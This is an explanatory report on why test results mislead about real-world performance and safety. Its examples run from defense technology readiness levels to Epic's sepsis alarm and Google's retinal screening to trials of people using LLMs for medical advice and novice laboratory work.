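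In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (2015), Katz, Sarkani and colleagues measured the technology maturity of 37 weapon systems by readiness level and their design maturity by the percentage of engineering drawings ready for release. Both were related to schedule changes during development, but only design maturity was related to changes in cost. The study could have missed an effect of technology maturity on cost, because a simple test on 37 systems would detect a true correlation of 0.3 less than half the time.

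GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) also provides evidence for measures of design. GAO analyzed 21 programs that had completed development and started production, and checked whether those that followed its recommended practices had done better. Three practices made a statistically significant difference. Two of them are due by the critical design review, which comes before a program builds prototypes representative of the production model.

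| Practice | Unit cost growth: followed / not followed | Schedule growth: followed / not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development | −13.1% / 33.6% | 11.6% / 46.3% |
| At least 90% of drawings released by the critical design review | −5.5% / 45.1% | 10.3% / 50.3% |
| Integrated prototype tested by the critical design review | No significant difference | 13.3% / 43.2% |

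These differences are large, and all three practices concern the system as a whole. GAO also recommends starting with mature technology, but that practice is not on the list. GAO explains that for many practices, too few programs had complied to give a significant result, so the omission is not evidence that technology maturity doesn't matter.

GAO calls the analysis exploratory. It used a 90% confidence level, so about one comparison in ten would look significant even if there were no real difference. The sample also excludes programs cancelled before production, which may include some of the worst failures. Estimates from so few programs can also change easily. Nextgov's *More reality checks could help keep DOD programs on time* (2022) gives GAO's figures for an early design review as 36% less cost growth and 31% less schedule growth, whereas the 2020 analysis found gaps of 46.7 and 34.7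 percentage points.

Late drawings may also be a symptom of the problems that raise costs rather than their cause, since a program already in trouble will probably release its drawings late. Drawings come later than the readiness scores that a program needs at its start. A program's outcome is easier to predict from halfway through than from the beginning, so design maturity has an advantage in this comparison that may be unrelated to integration.

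*A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs* (Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite of what GAO would expect. Among 19 programs from GAO's annual reports, those with more mature technology at the start of development tended to have larger cost overruns. The researchers chose programs with several consecutive years of nearly complete data, which may have favored long-running programs, and 19 cases are too few to overturn the other findings. The study also found that immature technology was a major reason given for overruns early in a program. But those reasons came from GAO's written explanations, so this result partly reflects GAO's existing views.

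### The evidence from prototype demonstrations

A readiness score summarizes demonstrations, so the demonstrations themselves might predict better. *The Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapon Systems* (Copeland, Holzer and colleagues, 2015) compared 70 major programs that had demonstrated a system prototype before development with 47 that had not. Between 2006 and 2011, average cost growth was 7.8% in the first group and 17.6% in the second, a reduction of about 56%. Copeland and colleagues report a reduction of as much as 125% because they divided the difference by the smaller figure.

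Programs with prototypes also took an average of 9.1 years from start to first usable capability, compared with 11 years for those without. They had released 74% of their drawings by the critical design review, compared with 51% for the others. But when Copeland and colleagues measured cost growth from each program's first full estimate, the advantage disappeared.

Some programs in the prototype group may have had a readiness assessment but no successful prototype demonstration. Copeland and colleagues did not confirm a prototype test in every case. They generally assumed that a program had demonstrated a prototype if it had held an assessment and identified critical technologies, because those technologies should have reached level 6. But their data include 25 programs that entered development with technologies below that level.

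Timing creates another bias. Congress made level 6 a legal requirement in 2006, and the researchers assumed that every program starting after that had demonstrated a prototype. Their data ended in 2012, and they compared only completed events. A program that started in 2007 could therefore count toward the average time to a usable capability only if it finished within about five years, while older programs could count even if they took fifteen. This would make prototypes appear to save time even if they had no effect.

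The same problem affects the evidence on policy. Reported cost growth averaged 26.2% for programs that began development before the Pentagon adopted readiness levels in July 2001 and 3.6% for those that began later, but the later programs had had less time to go over budget.

The 2006 law also made the scores harder to interpret. Before the law, 25 programs began with technologies below level 6, but every program after it reported level 6 or higher. Programs may have matured their technologies earlier, as Congress intended, or assessors may have become more generous once a program's approval depended on the score. Either way, the scores now vary less, which makes them less useful for telling good programs from bad ones.

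### Hidden assumptions in forecasts

Readiness levels may predict cost and schedule growth less well than some statistical models suggest. El-Khoury and Kenley report published models with R² values of about 0.9, meaning they account for about 90% of the variation in the outcome. Conrow reanalyzed the data behind one of them and got 0.26. For another paper, he adjusted the results for the small number of data points and got 0.52 and 0.02. A model with few data points can fit its own data closely but predict new cases badly. Several of these models had also averaged the readiness levels.

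El-Khoury and Kenley sort such models by how much they assume. The weakest assumption is that technologies pass through the levels in order. The next is that each step has its own typical duration, and the third is that a technology's early progress helps predict its later progress. The strongest is that the level number measures maturity and risk. They find good support for the ordering but only partial support for the number as a measure of risk, since a technology at level 6 may have a longer and more expensive path ahead than one at level 2.

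The researchers had little data available. One dataset covers 582 Army technologies but records planned dates, not actual ones, and the researchers had to read these off charts with errors of up to half a year. The other contains the histories of 19 NASA technologies, reconstructed from interviews. All 19 reached at least level 6, so the dataset can't show how often technologies fail before that level.

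Between levels 5 and 6, the NASA data only weakly support GAO's view that risk falls as technology matures, because nearly all of the drop in uncertainty comes from one technology. The standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9, which measures how unpredictable that time is, falls from more than ten years at level 5 to 5.6 years at level 6. These figures include the tiltrotor, used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

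In the NASA data, technologies that moved quickly through one early level tended to move quickly through the next. The time taken to go from level 2 to 3 and the time taken to go from 3 to 4 had a correlation of 0.91. The time taken to go from level 6 to 7 had little relation to the time taken for any of the first four steps, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.34. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this may be because the technology passes at level 6 from a research laboratory to a team building an operational system. This is weak evidence, because only 12 technologies have complete histories, but it fits the idea that success in the laboratory is a poor guide to what happens once the system, its surroundings and the people responsible for it change.

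### The case for a common language

The scale was originally meant to help researchers and mission planners talk about readiness, so its defenders can reply that it was never meant to forecast budgets. It still helps when one group hands a technology to another. An interviewee at John Deere said that matching technology readiness levels (TRLs) to stages of product development helps people understand that they shouldn't invent new technology in the middle of a product program. But the company had not formally matched the two, and the interviewee described a team still inventing technology on a product schedule. A director at Raytheon valued the lowest-score method because it "draws a red line around the low TRLs" and prompts the manager to put resources into fixing them.

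A readiness scale can be useful for starting a conversation about the evidence, even if its scores don't predict anything. At Bombardier, reviewers disagreed about whether a simulation was enough, which revealed that they had different standards of proof. That was useful for reviewing the evidence, although the disagreement looks like a flaw if the aim is precise measurement.

The defense works less well once the score reaches people who weren't at the review. They see a 6 and may never learn that half the reviewers wanted another test. In the survey by Tomaschek and colleagues, 75 of 167 respondents said that customers required their organizations to use readiness levels, and a supplier has an incentive to report the level its customer wants.

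There is also little evidence that formal reviews improve results. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or program performance. Riskier programs may be more likely to get a formal review, so the reviews could be helping even if reviewed programs do no better than the rest.

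### From cost and delay to safety

The prediction studies by Katz, GAO, Copeland, Hans and El-Khoury measured cost, delay and progress in development. None counted accidents, injuries or dangerous failures in use, so they apply to safety only by analogy. For example, GAO found that a practice was associated with 30 percentage points less schedule growth, but did not estimate how many injuries the same practice would prevent.

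The problems with the scale apply more directly to safety. Averaging ordinal scores is unsound whether the outcome is cost or injury, and a dangerous fault can arise between two safe components just as an expensive one can. El-Khoury and Kenley also note that readiness levels provide at most partial information about the likelihood of a problem and little about its consequences. A navigation system could be rated level 7 in both a warehouse robot and a passenger aircraft, although its failure would probably do more harm in the aircraft.

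Cost overruns and delays can also result from making a system safer. Suppose engineers find a fault in a vehicle's brakes shortly before delivery and spend a year redesigning them. The program will be late and over budget, and in all of these studies it would count as a worse result than a program that delivered the faulty brakes on time.

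## Two clinical systems in real hospitals and clinics

Medicine allows a more direct check on safety evidence than weapons acquisition does, because hospitals record who fell ill and when, so researchers can compare an AI system's predictions with what happened to the patients. They call this external validation when the patients come from somewhere that was not involved in building the system.

Two systems show different ways that test results can mislead. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that was much less accurate outside the company's own tests. Google's retinal screening system, which looks for eye disease in photographs, stayed accurate on the photographs it accepted but rejected many others. Clinics also had to cope with slow uploads and extra appointments, which the accuracy figures did not measure.

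### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning before the illness becomes obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. By 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using Epic's record-keeping software. Epic had built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

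Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases an alarm catches against the share of other patients it flags by mistake, as the score needed to trigger it falls. An AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, but it doesn't tell a hospital how many alerts to expect.

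Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alarm threshold set at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the stays divide as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
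| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure for an uncommon illness, because an alarm that never went off would have been correct for 93% of stays, compared with 80% for this one.

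### Why the accuracy fell

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the two teams counted different events. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. His team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

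The two teams disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began, but Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic could have tested its model at a hospital identical to Michigan's and still have published a misleading figure, because it credited the model for cases that doctors had already noticed, when hospitals wanted warning of the others.

The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and a test that includes the later score counts it as a successful prediction. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, which measured the effect of timing in about 77,000 hospitalized adults. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only scores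 from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. An alarm is most useful before the doctor orders that test, when this one was barely better than guessing.

Results also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. The two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%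 had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with rates below 5% both reached 0.72. In terms of the failure-rate formula, the hospitals with sicker patients, which also had the most sepsis, had a larger share of the kinds of patients the model handled badly.

A correct alert helps only if someone responds to it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the alarm's alerts in 2023. It attributes this partly to workload and fatigue from false alarms.

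### Epic's response and its revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but not an ordinary ward. Epic added that even this setup would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

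A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but the alarm already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. The 183 patients are a better argument for the alarm, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, so they were the people it was supposed to help. But the hospital would have had to deal with 38 alerts for each of them, and the patient would have benefited only if the alert came early enough and somebody acted on it.

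Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases analyzed.

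| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time the company's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. The new version beat the old one at every site, where the old one had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. It also depended much less on what doctors had already done. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test. This helps interpret the 2024 study too, because it shows that an alarm need not do much worse before doctors become suspicious, even though patients look healthier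 then.

The last column of the table is less encouraging. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Epic advises ignoring its scores until then. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis during that time, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them received a usable warning, the alarm caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%. This gap depends on how fast a hospital can draw blood and run the test, which has nothing to do with the model.

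The thresholds also differ widely. A hospital that copied Emory's setting of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases if its patients resembled Michigan's. All four systems had retrained the model on their own records before switching it on, so the study can't show how the model performs as delivered.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did test the model as delivered, at three hospitals in the Boston area where it ran without showing staff its scores. They calculated its accuracy in three ways:

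- The usual method gives one result per patient. It takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.
- An hourly method asks, again and again during the stay, whether the latest scores predict sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.
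- The researchers then repeated the hourly method but muted the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since the usual one leaves out any false alarms that a sepsis patient set off earlier in the stay. But 0.62 may be too low for other hospitals. When Wong, Currey and colleagues assessed individual scores with a 12-hour horizon, they got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Retraining and the method of calculation may each explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour since admission and averaged them. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of admission, so a method that pools all the hours can give a model a higher AUC simply because it scores new arrivals higher.

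By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Retinal screening from laboratory to clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors can detect it in a photograph of the back of the eye, and they can usually prevent the worst damage if they find it early. Google trained a system to read such photographs, using more than 130,000 images from an American collection and Indian hospitals, and first published its accuracy in 2016.

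*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares test results over the following years. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes or patients that the system caught, and specificity is the share of the others that it correctly cleared.

| Test | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored US photographs, 2016 | Retinopathy needing referral | 97.5% | 93.4% |
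| Stored French photographs, 2016 | Retinopathy needing referral | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Stored Thai photographs, 2019 | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Patients in Thai clinics, 2022 | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Patients in Indian clinics, 2025 | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The tests counted somewhat different conditions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 2016 figures also come from the more sensitive of two settings. Still, performance did not collapse as it did for the first sepsis model. The lowest sensitivity comes from *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a study of 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Thai retina specialists who read the same photographs caught only 84.8% of the sight-threatening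 disease, with almost the same specificity as the system.

The accuracy held up partly because the system had an easier task than the sepsis alarm. The disease is already visible in the photograph, and a panel of specialists can later check the system's answer against the same photograph. The image also doesn't depend on whether a doctor has started treatment.

Both studies also left out some difficult cases. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 images, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. The 2022 study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph. A clinic can't exclude patients this way, because each one needs some kind of answer.

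### What happened in the Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for assessment, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. They made regular visits over eight months, alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy.

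The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had trained it on good photographs and made it reject poor ones to avoid unreliable results. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The rejection rate ranged from 8% to 39%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

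When the system rejected an image, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Someone with no sign of disease could lose wages and have to make a long trip. Nurses who thought the eye looked healthy found this frustrating, and some spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

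None of these problems would count as an error in an accuracy test. Researchers drop rejected photographs before they calculate sensitivity. A stricter quality filter can therefore raise the published accuracy by removing the hardest images, while sending more patients away.

The effect on patients depends on how many of those with rejected images attend the follow-up appointment. Suppose that the system rejects 21% of images and catches 97% of disease in the rest, that disease is equally common among patients with accepted and rejected images, and that specialists catch every case they see. The service then finds about 98% of cases if all the patients referred for follow-up attend, but about 87% if only half do, even though the system's measured accuracy is the same. The true figure could be lower, because older people's photographs are harder to read.

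The researchers dealt with the unnecessary referrals by changing the procedure, not the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records, so that patients traveled only if they needed to. This took up the time of specialists, who were in short supply in Thailand.

The system did help when it worked. Nurses could immediately refer a patient with signs of disease, and Beede said one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

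Rejected images remained common in later use. In India, where the system had screened about 600,000 patients, Brant and colleagues checked 4,537 images from 45 sites. The system rejected 20.9% of them, while specialists found only 13.1% too poor to assess, so specialists could have read at least 351 of the rejected images. The system rejected about a third of the images from patients over 60. The Indian service referred everyone with a rejected image, which protects patients if they attend the referral but again burdens them and the hospital.

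### How much accuracy clinical AI loses at new sites

Epic's first sepsis model did unusually badly on outside data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) reviews 572 studies of models that predict whether intensive care patients will get worse. When researchers tested such models on outside data, the AUC fell by an average of 0.037, and in about half of cases by more than 0.05. Models that predict kidney injury often lost 0.05 to 0.1, according to *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025). By comparison, Patel and colleagues' pooled AUC for Epic's model, 0.65, is 0.11 to 0.18 below the range the company reported.

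These averages cover only the models that were externally validated. Of the 572 intensive care studies, 84 included an external validation, and those 84 drew heavily on two well-known American databases. A model that does well on both databases may still fail in a hospital unlike the ones that supplied the data.

Losses in performance also vary among products from a single company. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of five Epic models. The general deterioration model scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported. The readmission model fell from 0.73 to 0.70, the model that predicts death within a year or so from 0.89 to 0.76, and the missed-appointment model from 0.77 to about 0.62. A buyer could not have predicted these differences from Epic's own figures, in which the model that predicts death scored highest of the five.

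In imaging, the AUC may not show a problem that appears once a clinic picks a threshold. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most outside tests, but specificity fell by as much as 24%. A system like this still detects disease at the new hospital, but it also flags many more healthy people for further tests.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters in another health system's emergency departments and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. A sepsis model can therefore stay accurate at a new site, so the difficulty of predicting sepsis is not enough to explain the first Epic model's poor performance.

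High accuracy doesn't guarantee better patient outcomes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 54 randomized trials, about three-quarters of which favored the AI system. When trials of tools that predict illness or support decisions had neutral or mixed results, the tool often interrupted clinicians with an alert that required a response.

### Monitoring after approval

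In 2020, the standards for approving medical AI in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not require evidence that patients fared better, according to MIT Technology Review. Approval under such standards leaves much to learn after a system is installed. Camera settings and patients change, and an update meant to improve a system can make it worse.

For a thorough check of the Indian retinal program, the team drew roughly 400 images at random about once a quarter from everything the system had read, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. Brant and colleagues believe this was the first large published check of any approved eye-screening AI in routine use. Most of them worked for Google, its sister company Verily or the Indian hospital group that used the system, so the check was not independent. They acknowledge that such monitoring is expensive but recommend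 that every company do it and publish the results.

Even this check leaves some uncertainty about the most dangerous errors. Among readable images, the sample contained 146 with severe disease, and the system referred all of those patients. With only 146 cases, however, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers estimate that the program has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean several hundred missed patients.

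A sepsis alarm is harder to monitor because it can change the records that researchers use to judge it. In the 2026 study of four health systems, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the alert may then count as correct. But if the early treatment prevents organ failure, the same alert will look like a false alarm.

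Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests the new version did not change doctors' habits much. But all four health systems had already been using the old version, so any effect of having an alarm at all would have been present in both periods. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before switching it on, which avoids the problem for a while. The four health systems could not run both versions silently for comparison because their staff already depended on the alerts.

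Silent testing also can't reveal cases that nobody noticed. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received a culture and antibiotics. If the doctors and the alarm both missed a patient's sepsis, the record would not show a missed case.

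## Trials that put people between the model and the task

The nurses who photographed eyes in Thailand and the hospital staff who received sepsis alerts were trained for their part of the work. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually has no training, and must decide what to type, how much of the reply to believe and what to do next. Yet developers often test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving them complete questions and marking the answers.

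Two randomized trials show how far tests of a model alone can be from what people achieve with it. In a trial of medical advice, the models' scores when tested alone greatly overstated how much they would help the public. A trial in a biology laboratory found that models had no significant effect on beginners' performance of the core tasks, although written tests had raised fears that models would help beginners do dangerous work.

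### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 people in the UK for a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Each participant received one of ten medical scenarios and had to say what condition might explain it and where to seek help. Doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the correct answers. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a crippling headache on a night out and finds it painful to look down. The correct answer is that he has bleeding around the brain and needs to go to an emergency department.

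The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a web search. The figures below come from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

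| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| People without a model | 47.0% | About 43% |

People using a chatbot named a relevant condition at least a quarter less often than the control group, although, judging by the models' scores, they should have done so about twice as often.

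The last column matters more for safety, because a patient who reaches the emergency department in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease. The models had a smaller advantage here on their own, and it disappeared when people used them. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care, so a model's score on one question did not reliably predict its score on the other.

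In the trial reported in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the other participants. This supports the conclusion that the chatbots did not help, which is narrower than the article's description of them as a risk to patients. However, one group could have made more dangerous mistakes than the other despite the similar overall scores.

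### Where the information was lost

The conversation logs show roughly where relevant conditions were missed. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it received the whole scenario. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, it named one in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points by the time the model replied, and by at least 31 more between the reply and the participant's answer.

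Participants often left out details that the model needed. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway meal, but not where the pain was or how often it came, which a doctor would have asked. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors had already reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. A written scenario contains the results of that questioning, so much of the diagnostic work is done before the model receives it. The computer scientist Ute Schmid told heise that it was somewhat misleading to say the models did better "alone", because people with expertise had probably written the questions they were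 given.

Participants also had trouble using the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants adopted about 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, since a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition even if its entries are picked at random. But the replies were sometimes inconsistent. GPT-4o treated one description of a headache as an emergency and a nearly identical one as minor. A participant who saw only one of these replies could not have known about the inconsistency.

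The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well participants did when using them. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA, a standard set of such questions, than participants did with the models' help. Some MedQA scores above 80% corresponded to user scores below 20%.

The participants were acting, and real patients might describe their pain more fully or less coherently. The Decoder also notes that the researchers accessed the models directly, without the instructions a finished chat product adds, and did not test models that reason at length before answering.

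### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,300 people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean's team tried this, telling a model to act as a patient, use everyday language and avoid medical knowledge. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time. That is closer to the real users' result than the scores of the models tested alone, but it would still have led a developer to the wrong decision, because the simulated patients did better than the control group's 47.0% and the real users did worse than the control group.

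Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly changed course where a person would have objected. This made the agent's success rate look better than it was with people. Models with higher general ability were not reliably better at imitating customers, so developers can't count on newer models to solve the problem.

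Tests with simulated users don't always overstate a system's performance. In *Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 comparison of simulated and human users, agents omitted information or got it wrong in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with people, depending on the group. They took the right action with the wrong details in 32.2% of cases with simulated users. With people, that rate ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% and was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that the single figure for simulated users doesn't show. A company that already has users can build its tests from real conversations, but a new product has no conversations to draw on.

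### Newer models and other users

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, so newer ones might do better. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner on the trial team writes that studies of newer systems for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

But one prominent triage study of a newer system included no users. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They gave it written cases, told it to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure comes from 64 responses to variants of four cases. They ran the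 basic version of each case on six models from other product lines and recent releases. The models underestimated urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompts, but in 50% when they received the same facts in a patient's words and replied in prose. In every one of those prose failures, the model recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the category for 24 to 48 hours.

In a separate experiment with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 looked much safer when it could write freely. It recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered answer. The format of a test can therefore raise or lower the measured danger before any user is involved.

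A larger study with real patients found that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked questions before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, judged by whether the correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that followed a doctor's standard questions and versions that chose their own.

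Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to what users left out or misdescribed. That explains only part of the poor results, because participants also failed to use correct suggestions. The Google study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list but not what patients concluded from it, so it can't show whether better questions lead to better decisions.

Some users do benefit. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can check a suggestion against what they have learned. But expertise alone isn't enough. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which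 a model did well alone but did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The physicians may have had less to gain, or may have trusted their own judgment over a correct answer from the model.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

When the concern is misuse, a high test score is evidence of risk. Language models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers feared that the models could help a beginner do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

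Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for a procedure of concern. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

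Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

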